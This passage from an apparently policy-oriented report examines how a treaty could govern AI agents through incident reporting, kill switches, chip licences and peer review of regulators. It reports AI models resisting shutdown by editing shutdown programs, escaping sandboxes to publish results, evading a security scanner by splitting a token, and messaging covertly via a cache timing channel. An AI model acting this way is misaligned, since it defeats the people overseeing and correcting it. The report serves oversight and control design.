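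### Reasons to keep quiet

A government weighs the cost of admitting an incident, *R*, against the cost of hiding it and having others find out, *H*. If the chance of discovery is *p*, hiding is cheaper when:

*pH* < *R*

If being found out would hurt a government three times as much as admitting an incident, and the government considers only this harm, it will report when it thinks the chance of discovery is above one in three. People will almost certainly notice if an agent shuts down a foreign hospital, but they may not notice if one reads part of a statistics database. Governments in a treaty are therefore likely to report least often the incidents that other countries can't see.

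*R* could be high for AI. A detailed report may show a rival how capable an agent is and which safeguards it got past. Triolo told VOA that how long the US-China channel lasted would depend on how the countries protected sensitive information. Beijing would also have to expect that Washington would use an admission against it. On 20 November, Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said that American limits on China's access to chips were getting tighter.

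Governments sometimes quickly punish a country for honestly reporting a danger. South African scientists told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa the next day. South Africa's government complained that the world was punishing it for being good at detecting new variants.

The risk of retaliation can give a government a reason to report an incident. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. If a Chinese company's agent disabled an American power station, the Chinese government would have a strong reason to explain quickly that nobody had ordered it. An attacker would say the same, so the Chinese government would have to offer evidence to be believed, such as the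 agent's log and proof that the government had stopped the run.

### Separating reports from punishment

Aviation makes incidents easier to report. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA.

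The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting system in 1976 and had NASA run it, because NASA has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can usually avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. International rules require the country where an aircraft crashes to notify the countries that registered, designed and built it. They define the purpose of the investigation as preventing accidents, not assigning blame. Ansari looks to aviation safety reporting for lessons on governing AI inference.

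An AI treaty could send reports to a technical body and bar governments from using them as evidence for fines or sanctions. Victims could still sue over the harm, using evidence they gathered themselves. California already offers a more limited protection by exempting incident reports from its public records law.

Anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation, because only a few companies could have run a test with 1,200 agents, as OpenAI did. Pilots also have an unusually strong interest in safety because they are on the plane. If reporting protects a company, it might report a series of incidents without fixing the cause, so the protection should lapse if the same failure happens again.

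It could also lapse when the victim goes public first, which would give companies a reason to look harder for their own agents' mistakes. That would have been harsh on OpenAI in July, since it didn't yet know the agents were its own. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack within three days of it ending, and OpenAI had far better access to the agents' records.

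## The capacity to shut agents down

A government that learns of an incident while the agents are still running will want someone to stop them. Refineries and chemical plants already have systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous, and some American politicians want a "kill switch" that would do the same for AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them (IT Brew, *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*). Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified.

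### Where a stop can act

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that an agent can be stopped at many levels, from its software down to the power supply. Each level has an owner who can stop the agent there, and that owner may not be the company that developed the model. The table below uses the example of a company that pays its suppliers using a rented model. The speeds are rough estimates of how quickly the technology allows the agent to be stopped once somebody has decided to act.

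| What stops | Who can stop it | How fast | What else stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | The user, the company or an automated monitor | Seconds | Little or nothing | Payments already sent, scheduled jobs, sub-agents that nobody tracked |
| One customer's access | The model provider | Seconds to minutes | All the customer's other agents | Accounts under other names, agents that switch to another provider |
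| One model across a provider | The provider, plus any cloud company that also serves the model | Minutes to hours | Every product that uses the model | Copied weights, agents using other models |
| A data centre | Its operator or electricity supplier | Seconds for a power cut, longer for an orderly stop | Every other customer's work | The same agents in other data centres |
| The chips | Whoever controls their licences or off-switch | Seconds, or until the licence expires | Everything on those chips | Agents on chips without the feature, scripts on ordinary servers |

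Stopping a model doesn't stop any ordinary software it has started. Suppose the agent writes a script on Monday that pays a supplier every Friday, and the provider cuts off the model on Wednesday. The script doesn't need the model, so Friday's payment still goes out. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out that even an instruction the agent sent directly may go through after the stop, so someone has to check which payments are still pending.

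Shutting an agent down also can't undo what it has already published. In one internal test, OpenAI told its long-running model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it, and six record-setting entries in a public programming contest later cited it. The leak did no harm, but stolen passwords would have spread just as easily.

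### Finding the right switch

Choosing a level takes information that officials may not have in an emergency. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, they need to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to halt it, who can carry that out and how to tell whether it worked. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal who uses a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader actions at once. During the attack on Hugging Face, officials would not have known which company to order to stop it, because OpenAI did not link the agents to its own tests until a week after the attack ended.

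Acting on a wrong guess can make things worse. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital began making millions of unintended trades. Staff removed an update from the servers that were working properly, and those servers then started sending bad orders too. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In a milder case on 5 July, a repair at OpenAI wiped its agents' unauthorised message board, but the agents rebuilt it after tests resumed.

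If nobody knows which process is responsible, cutting an agent's connections may work better than trying to stop the agent. Gulf News reports that in August Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended preparing for this. Its guidance says emergency controls may need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the machines running their models.

Deciding whether to stop an agent can take much longer than stopping it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 tokens in that hour, and 1,200 such agents produce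 216 million. A treaty deadline should therefore run from the first alert, because a company could easily meet one that ran from the order to stop, even after hours of indecision.

### Off-switches in the chips

An off switch built into the chips could work even if the company running them refused to cooperate. In the simplest design, a chip turns itself off when it receives a signed command, but the owner could defeat this by blocking the command.

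An expiring licence, as in Aguirre's metering plan, avoids this weakness. The chip keeps running only while an authority sends it signed renewals, so an owner who blocks the authority's messages stops the chip. But the chip stops only when its current licence expires. If an emergency begins at a random point in a 24-hour licence, the chip runs for another 12 hours on average. One-hour licences would cut the average delay to 30 minutes, but the authority would have to issue about 1,100 licences a second for 4 million chips. A fault lasting more than an hour in the authority's computers would also shut down all of them, including chips that hospitals were using.

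Scher and Thiergart say the secure processor they describe could control which other chips a chip may communicate with. An authority could then take the less drastic step of breaking up a large group of chips without turning any of them off, although agents small enough to run on one chip would keep running.

None of this is ready for use against a hostile state. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies for overseeing chips still need to be built or stress-tested. Some commercial products help willing owners control their agents. According to IT Brew, Nvidia's Sentry, launched on 28 September, is meant to monitor agents and quarantine any that go outside their boundaries. But a government hiding a forbidden agent would have good reason to disable such controls.

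### What OpenAI's pauses involved

OpenAI paused parts of its work several times in 2026, which gives some idea of what stopping involves in practice.

| Pause | What stopped | Time to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running model, before July | Internal use of one model | Unpublished; limited access returned several weeks before 20 July |
| Research clusters, after the Hugging Face attack | Runs of frontier models that could execute code or use internet tools | Varied by workload; many were still paused on 18 August |
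| Reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | Training of the latest models intended for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited longer |
| Most capable models, from 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal inference with tools | 11 days, until 1 October |

OpenAI's August announcement described a partial stop. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

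Restarting took much more work than stopping. In the research clusters, OpenAI restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then examined each workload to decide whether it could safely resume, and some needed changes first. The new monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers.

The September pause began after a model found a way onto the internet. In a statement quoted by the Press Trust of India, OpenAI said it was pausing both training and inference with tools, with tool use "defined broadly". It then had teams of its own agents attack the research environment. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) says the agents found ways out of virtual machines and a way to message one another by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could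 easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

OpenAI resumed training and internal inference after making repairs and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research described flaws they had found during an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

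OpenAI has since made some of these precautions routine. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of one the company had held back.

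The pauses are weaker evidence of how a shutdown would go in a public emergency. They covered OpenAI's internal work, so they don't show what happens when a hospital or bank suddenly loses agents it relies on. The dates and scope also come from the company's own accounts. A treaty partner would need to see which workloads were affected and some evidence that they had stopped, because "we have paused training" could refer to one run or to thousands.

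### Models that interfere with shutdown

An agent may also prevent its own shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, changed the shutdown program so that they could continue. In later versions of the test, some did this even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, one of them in up to 97% of runs.

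Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the original instructions were ambiguous, because the model had been told both to finish the problems and to expect a shutdown. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade's later results weaken the case that confusion fully explains the interference, but they also varied greatly with the wording of the prompt. In 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that several models had tampered with the shutdown of another model without being asked to protect it.

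Researchers disagree about whether such results point to a drive for self-preservation or to training that rewards finishing the task. Engineers designing a shutdown switch have to plan for the behaviour either way. OpenAI's long-running model did something similar when a security scanner blocked it from using a password-like token. It split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. An agent might also get around a shutdown program that it can edit. It is safer to put the switch on a separate machine that the agent has no permission to use, and to have the switch cut off the agent's accounts, network and computing power.

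### What a drill can show

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. The organisation should test the agents as a team, because agents that stop individually may still keep one another's work going. California may soon require something similar. On 18 November a panel of experts advised the state to make developers of large AI systems show that they can shut down models in an emergency, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

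In an international drill, observers could choose the data centre and time without warning. The operator would have 100 harmless test agents running, some with sub-agents on rented servers and some with jobs scheduled for later that day. The observers would give the shutdown order, start a clock and count what was still active after ten minutes. They would check again the next day, since a forgotten scheduled job might not run until then.

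A good result would show that the operator can stop its agents, but not that a government would order a shutdown in a crisis. The government might not if the agents were defending its own networks or attacking a country it was happy to see attacked.

OpenAI's past behaviour offers a little evidence that it would be willing to stop. It has promised to respond to unacceptable risks with measures that include "slowing or stopping" its work, and the 2026 pauses suggest that it meant this. But it chose those pauses itself, after failures in its own systems, and they lasted days or weeks. Nobody knows whether it would stop for longer while competitors carried on, or whether the US government would let it stop at China's request. The California panel evidently expected some companies to refuse, because it recommended letting state officials order a shutdown when a company won't act, but no authority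 has similar power over national governments.

An automatic trigger makes a shutdown depend less on whether anyone is willing to order it. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% during most of the trading day, and in March 2020 this happened four times without officials having to debate it. An AI company could likewise have its software cut off an agent if nobody had cleared a serious alert within 30 minutes. Chips with expiring licences would also stop automatically if the authority's computers withheld renewals while an alert was open. A government determined to keep its agents running could still remove the trigger after the observers had left.

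### A switch as a weapon

Giving other countries the switch would let them act when a government refuses to, but it would also create a new danger. The United States, for example, could turn off chips in China during a trade dispute or at the start of a war. Hackers who stole the signing key could also turn them off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches, and its security chief argued that chips should never have them.

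Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification mechanism that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. Engineers can do this cryptographically by dividing a signing key among five governments so that any three of them, but no fewer, can produce a valid signature.

It is difficult to choose how many governments should have to agree to a shutdown. Suppose, for illustration, that each government decides independently, with a 10% chance of supporting an abusive shutdown and an 80% chance of supporting a justified one.

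| Approval needed | Chance of an abusive shutdown | Chance of a justified shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One government acting alone | 10% | 80% |
| Both of two | 1% | 64% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring three of five governments to agree looks best in this example, but governments don't decide independently. If three of the five were close allies, one of them might be able to persuade the other two, and the protection against abuse would mostly disappear. An arrangement between only the United States and China would have to use one of the first two rules. Requiring both to agree would let each protect its own agents, just as each could block an inspection of itself under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted.

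Expiring licences need extra care because the chips stop when a licence isn't renewed. If all five governments had to sign every renewal, any one could shut down the chips by refusing. Letting any three renew a licence would fix this, since three governments would then have to refuse before a chip stopped.

The United States and Britain shared control of nuclear weapons in a similar way. From the late 1950s until 1963, American Thor missiles stood at British bases, and firing an armed one required keys from both an American and a British officer. If the two allies disagreed, the missile could not be fired, whereas agents keep running if governments disagree about a shutdown command.

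### What inspectors could check

A treaty could require each state to maintain its own switch, or it could create one that several states control together.

| | National switch | Joint switch |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | The state where the agents run | Several states together |
| What could go wrong | That state refuses or delays | Abuse, stolen keys or a deadlock |
| What inspectors could check | Surprise drills, staff on duty, records of earlier stops, the share of declared data centres covered | Chip designs, who holds the keys, records of approvals, tests on randomly chosen chips |
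| What they could miss | Unwillingness to act, undeclared agents | Hidden ways round the switch, undeclared chips |

The easiest use of a national switch to verify is the shutdown of a whole data centre, because power use falls sharply and a meter that both governments trust would show the drop. But a government would usually prefer to stop a single run or model, which interrupts fewer legitimate users. The meter might not register that change, so inspectors would need access to the operator's logs and network traffic. These records could be incomplete, which is already a problem with agent logs.

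Inspectors could test a joint switch by refusing to renew licences for a random sample of chips. Suppose 5% of the chips in a data centre of 10,000 have a hidden way to keep running. A test of 100 chips would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only eight chips had been altered, enough for one server, the chance of including any would be about 8%. The operator would have to move legitimate work elsewhere first, and agree to let the inspectors choose the chips at the last minute.

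A national switch could come much sooner, because drills need no new chips and don't give a rival any control. A later agreement could add a joint switch as a backup, which the other parties could use only if a state missed an agreed deadline for stopping its own agents. That would give the state a reason to act quickly. But the treaty would also have to settle who decides that an emergency has begun, because otherwise a government could declare one as an excuse to turn off a rival's chips.

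## Domestic enforcement and how other states could check it

A national off-switch works only if a national authority is prepared to use it, and most other rules on agents also depend on such an authority. Domestic regulators and courts would have to enforce the rules, since no foreign inspector will approve each payment or read each log. The other parties to a treaty would need a way to tell whether that enforcement was happening.

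### What works against whom

In a September 2026 study, Ansari sorts controls by the authority best placed to use them. He searched the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for twenty mechanisms for governing inference, from usage records to off-switches. Fifteen have a basis already in commercial use. Attestation for inference and a method of classifying workloads should take another two or three years. Zero-knowledge proofs and certificates for each answer still need research, and he calls energy metering for each request speculative.

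Companies use these fifteen for billing, preventing abuse and sharing out capacity, but that doesn't make them reliable evidence for a regulator. He therefore also rated all twenty against twelve kinds of adversary: developers, operators, users and people who fine-tune a model, each with low, medium or high capability. The table shows how many of the twenty he found adequate against users and operators.

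| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability, such as a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone using the model | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Whoever runs the model | 9 | 2 | 0 |

He rated seventeen mechanisms inadequate and three partly effective against a state that runs its own systems. Most of the inadequate ones, such as licences, filters, customer checks and off-switches, fail because they depend on a commercial platform, which a state with its own data centre doesn't need. Attestation and signed tool calls keep some value because they depend on keys that the state may not hold.

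The third partial rating, for rate limits, is harder to accept. Ansari reasons that an operator must still go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but an intelligence agency that owns the chips and wants fifty agents does not need that scale.

### Which tools suit a treaty

Ansari then asked which mechanisms would be the main tools in four settings.

| Setting | Main tools |
|---|---|
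| Domestic law | Usage records, customer identity, licences, output filters, regional restrictions, rate limits, off-switches |
| A treaty | Attestation, signed tool calls, evaluation reports, monitoring of cross-border inference, regional restrictions |
| Voluntary action by industry | Access to models' reasoning |
| Cloud platforms | Everything in the row for domestic law, plus signed tool calls, permission settings and sandboxes |

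He considers permission settings and sandboxes irrelevant to a treaty because a treaty can't usefully configure each company's software. Licences, filters, rate limits and off-switches play a supporting role. Governments can agree on common rules for them, but each has to apply those rules itself.

Of the five treaty tools, only attestation and signed tool calls are even partly effective against a state that runs its own systems. All but signed tool calls also have gaps in their present commercial form:

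- None of the four companies offers attestation with the models it serves.
- Evaluation reports rest on the developer's honesty, since no company cryptographically signs its results.
- Monitoring of cross-border inference, like regional restrictions, relies on records of where a provider routed a request. Those records don't prove which chips did the work.

States would still want the evaluation reports. Scher and Thiergart point out that tests of another country's models measure its progress more directly than its compute does. The test results could ease the pressure to race, provided each side believed the other had run its tests properly.

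The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second engineer re-rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness, agreed on five and differed by one step on two. Cohen's kappa measures how far such agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The raters agreed on five of the seven (71%). Given how often each used each rating, they would have agreed on 39% by chance, so kappa is 0.53. Ansari's main figure is 0.74, from a version of kappa that penalises near misses less, which he had committed to using in advance. He warns that a single changed rating would move the result by about 0.13.

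Nobody re-rated the adversary table or the mapping to treaties. The finding that no mechanism is adequate against a state therefore rests on one author's ratings, though his reason, that a state can leave the platform, is easy to follow. He also searched the companies' documents by keyword instead of reading them in full, and his copies date from May 2026.

### Reviewing the regulator

Given these ratings, the work could be divided. The treaty would set a duty, domestic regulators would apply it, and the other parties would review the regulators. In the example of the agent that pays suppliers, the treaty might bar any agent from paying a new supplier until a named person has approved it. Each regulator would decide how companies must do this and which of them to inspect. Reviewers from other countries would ask how many companies the regulator had inspected, what it found and what it did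 next.

The duty would have to specify a result, because companies build the same control in different ways. For output filtering, Amazon sells a layer that customers configure, while Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers. OpenAI offers a free checking service that the customer's software has to call, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four kinds of harm. Any of these methods would satisfy a treaty that required only "output filtering", however much harmful output got through.

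*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) puts reviews of this kind one step above self-reporting, which is how states account for their progress under the Paris climate agreement. The reviewers check whether a country has adopted suitable rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. Governments could begin without a treaty. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), discusses a suggestion that they copy the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose members agree on common standards against money laundering and review one another.

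### How reviews work in banking

FATF's members include the United States and China, and nine regional bodies extend its forty recommendations to about 200 jurisdictions. Assessors examine whether a country has the required laws and whether those laws work, and their visit focuses on the second question. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, the country must prove to the other members that it complies. The same rule would suit AI agents well, because a regulator that reported no incidents would have to show that it had looked for them.

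A country with poor results gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF names it publicly, usually on a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix their failings. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, notes that FATF gives priority to countries with larger financial sectors, such as those with more than $5 billion in assets. The thresholds are public, and the Basel Institute on Governance (2025) lists four, including failing ratings on fifteen or more recommendations.

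The reviews have changed laws much more than they have changed what regulators do. FATF (2022) reports that the share of countries with satisfactory laws and regulations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76%. Yet of the 120 countries assessed, 97% had low or moderate ratings for preventing money laundering in the private sector, and only 10% had effective supervision. Similarly, 52% of countries had adequate laws on who really owns a company, but only 9% applied them effectively. FATF complains of a "tick box" approach. The supervision figure is the worrying one for a treaty on agents, because each party would be relying on the others' supervision.

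Researchers disagree about why countries respond to being listed. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that listing works through markets, because banks and investors may pull back from the country. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, report results that cast doubt on this. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate that grey-listing cuts banking and capital inflows by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, and that countries recover only 40–70% of the loss after leaving the list. They say this isn't evidence that money laundering fell. Who is right about the market effect may not matter much, because a finance minister who fears the list will act whether or not the fear is justified.

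A critic at the British think tank RUSI writes in *What's the Point of the Financial Action Task Force Standards?* that FATF "seems to have lost its way" in pursuit of an elusive idea of effectiveness. A treaty on AI agents could have the same trouble, because the break-ins it prevents would be hard to count.

The pressure also falls on the wrong countries for enforcing rules on AI agents. Lagarda and Verastegui found the losses concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in those most open to trade. Most frontier AI companies are in the United States and China, which can ignore a list more easily than almost any other country. FATF evaluations are also slow. The fourth round began in 2013, and assessors had finished 120 of 205 jurisdictions by the end of 2021. The fifth began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years, during which AI companies will replace their models many times.

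### How reviews work in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits governments rather than airlines. Its *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* assesses whether a state can supervise its own aviation industry. Auditors examine eight elements, including the state's laws, trained inspectors, licensing, surveillance of operators and record of getting problems fixed. Each element has an obvious equivalent for an AI regulator. Between audits, ICAO monitors each state through an online system and checks claims of progress, according to its *USOAP CMA Report*.

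ICAO publishes a score for each state. It can also declare a "significant safety concern", which means that the state isn't supervising its airlines well enough. As ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains, this doesn't necessarily mean that any airline is unsafe. A treaty on agents would also need to separate the regulator's failings from the company's.

The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports that ICAO had audited 93% of its member states by the end of 2010 and found that their audit scores correlated with accident rates. But rich countries tend to have both better regulators and newer aircraft, so the correlation doesn't show that the audits prevented accidents.

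Thailand's experience is better evidence that audits change conduct. ICAO auditors found serious weaknesses there in early 2015, and Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand created a new regulator and made its international airlines requalify for their licences. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017. The audit worked because Thailand wanted access to other countries' airports, and those countries could restrict it. Countries that buy AI services could similarly restrict access to their markets, although blocking an agent is much harder than turning back an aircraft.

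### What AI regulators could show a reviewer

A foreign reviewer who visited today's AI regulators would find very different powers.

| Regime | What the authority can do | What a reviewer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, since 2 August 2026 | Demand documents, test general-purpose models, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and fine it 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Military and national security uses |
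| California's SB 53 | Receive incident reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Routine inspection of companies |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Ask companies to keep promises on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees | Any legal penalty |
| China's rules on generative AI, since 2023 | Require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that could influence opinion | Services not offered to the public in mainland China |

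The Commission could give a reviewer the most evidence. It can appoint independent experts to test a model and ask for access to the source code, and its files would show whether it had found a problem and what it did about it. But nearly all of these powers are new, so a reviewer in 2026 would be judging the law more than its enforcement, and FATF's figures show why that is a mistake.

California's maximum penalty is less than half of what Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for one model. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, which California's law does not. An audit gives a reviewer a document that neither the company nor the regulator wrote, though the company usually pays for it. California's auditor registry partly addresses this conflict of interest. A public register lets outsiders see who is auditing, and a regulator could remove an auditor who passed every company.

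The United States has no federal AI regulator that could be reviewed the way ICAO reviews an aviation authority. Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, but it is not legally binding. The auditors could still produce useful findings, but if a company ignored them, a foreign government would learn only that the company had broken a promise to the White House.

China's filing system gives its regulator a record of each covered service before launch, which European and American regulators mostly don't have. But the 2023 rules exempt companies and research bodies that don't offer their services to the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't cover an agent that a company runs only for its own staff or sells only abroad. China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, are aimed at products that imitate a person's character and hold emotional conversations,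 not at an agent's payments or passwords.

Elsewhere, a reviewer might struggle to find a duty to enforce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found twenty-three provisions that set up safety institutes, testing programmes or similar bodies but required nothing of companies. The stricter duties often came from other fields. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, expects qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. A peer review of rules on agents may be easiest to start with bank supervisors, since they already set some of the stricter duties and FATF's assessors already visit them.

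### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can also let outsiders watch its work continuously. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

It is unclear whether permanent evaluators have started work at either company. METR and Redwood Research's pilot review of OpenAI shows why such access is useful, because it found flaws that someone reading only the company's published reports could hardly have discovered. A permanent on-site evaluator could also check the fixes.

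American nuclear power plants have had this arrangement for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at each plant and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An evaluator invited by a company can be just as skilled and honest, but the company can withdraw the invitation. A law could fix this by giving the evaluator a right to enter, a duty to report to the regulator and protection from dismissal by the company.

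This might not reassure Beijing about an American company, or Washington about a Chinese one. Each would ask who chose the evaluators and whether those evaluators could speak to a foreign government. Teams with evaluators from both countries would be more convincing, but companies would fear exposing trade secrets, and governments would fear exposing military secrets.

### When the regulator is the suspect

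Peer review assumes that the regulator is trying to enforce the rules, even if it does so badly. When that assumption is false, outside observers can miss the cheating, as they did in sport. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) relies on national agencies and accredited laboratories to test athletes. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff of the accredited Russian laboratory passed athletes' urine samples through a hole in the wall at night, and the security service helped replace them with clean ones. WADA's observers at the Games raised no alarm.

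The Russian doping scheme came out because participants talked, including the director of the Moscow laboratory. Investigators then found physical evidence, such as scratches inside the caps of supposedly tamper-proof bottles. When Russia later handed over the laboratory's data as a condition of returning to good standing, WADA found that someone had deleted and altered records. A state that controls a company, its auditor and its regulator could falsify an agent's logs in much the same way, and a reviewer would find that the documents from all three agreed.

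A government can fall short of international rules without outright fraud, by passing a good law and then not enforcing it. The United States had long failed FATF's standard on company ownership. Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and in March 2024 FATF raised the country's rating to "largely compliant". A year later the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against American citizens and companies. A treaty could require states to report such changes within days, but the other parties would still have to decide how to respond.

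Selective enforcement is harder to prove. A regulator might treat foreign companies more strictly than domestic ones. Reviewers could compare how it handled similar incidents. If it investigated eight of ten involving foreign companies but only two of ten involving domestic ones, they could ask it to explain the difference, though the foreign cases might have been more serious. Fair enforcement can also look biased. Many of the leading companies that the European Commission supervises are American, so the US government may see any large fine as protectionism.

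Civilian regulators do not supervise every agent. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Aviation law makes a similar exception for military, customs and police aircraft, so ICAO's audits do not cover them. Governments are unlikely to accept a treaty on agents without such an exemption, but they could keep it narrow. It might cover an agency's own agents but not its contractors' other business. Each state could also name an official with security clearance to apply the same rules inside the exempt agencies, though other countries could not independently judge that official's work.

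A rival with serious doubts would therefore want evidence that doesn't pass through the regulator. Belfield suggests states might in time let an international agency's auditors into their data centres to run tests. Reviewers could also choose companies at random and question their engineers without the regulator in the room. A state that accepted this would let foreigners inspect its companies directly, which domestic enforcement was supposed to make unnecessary.
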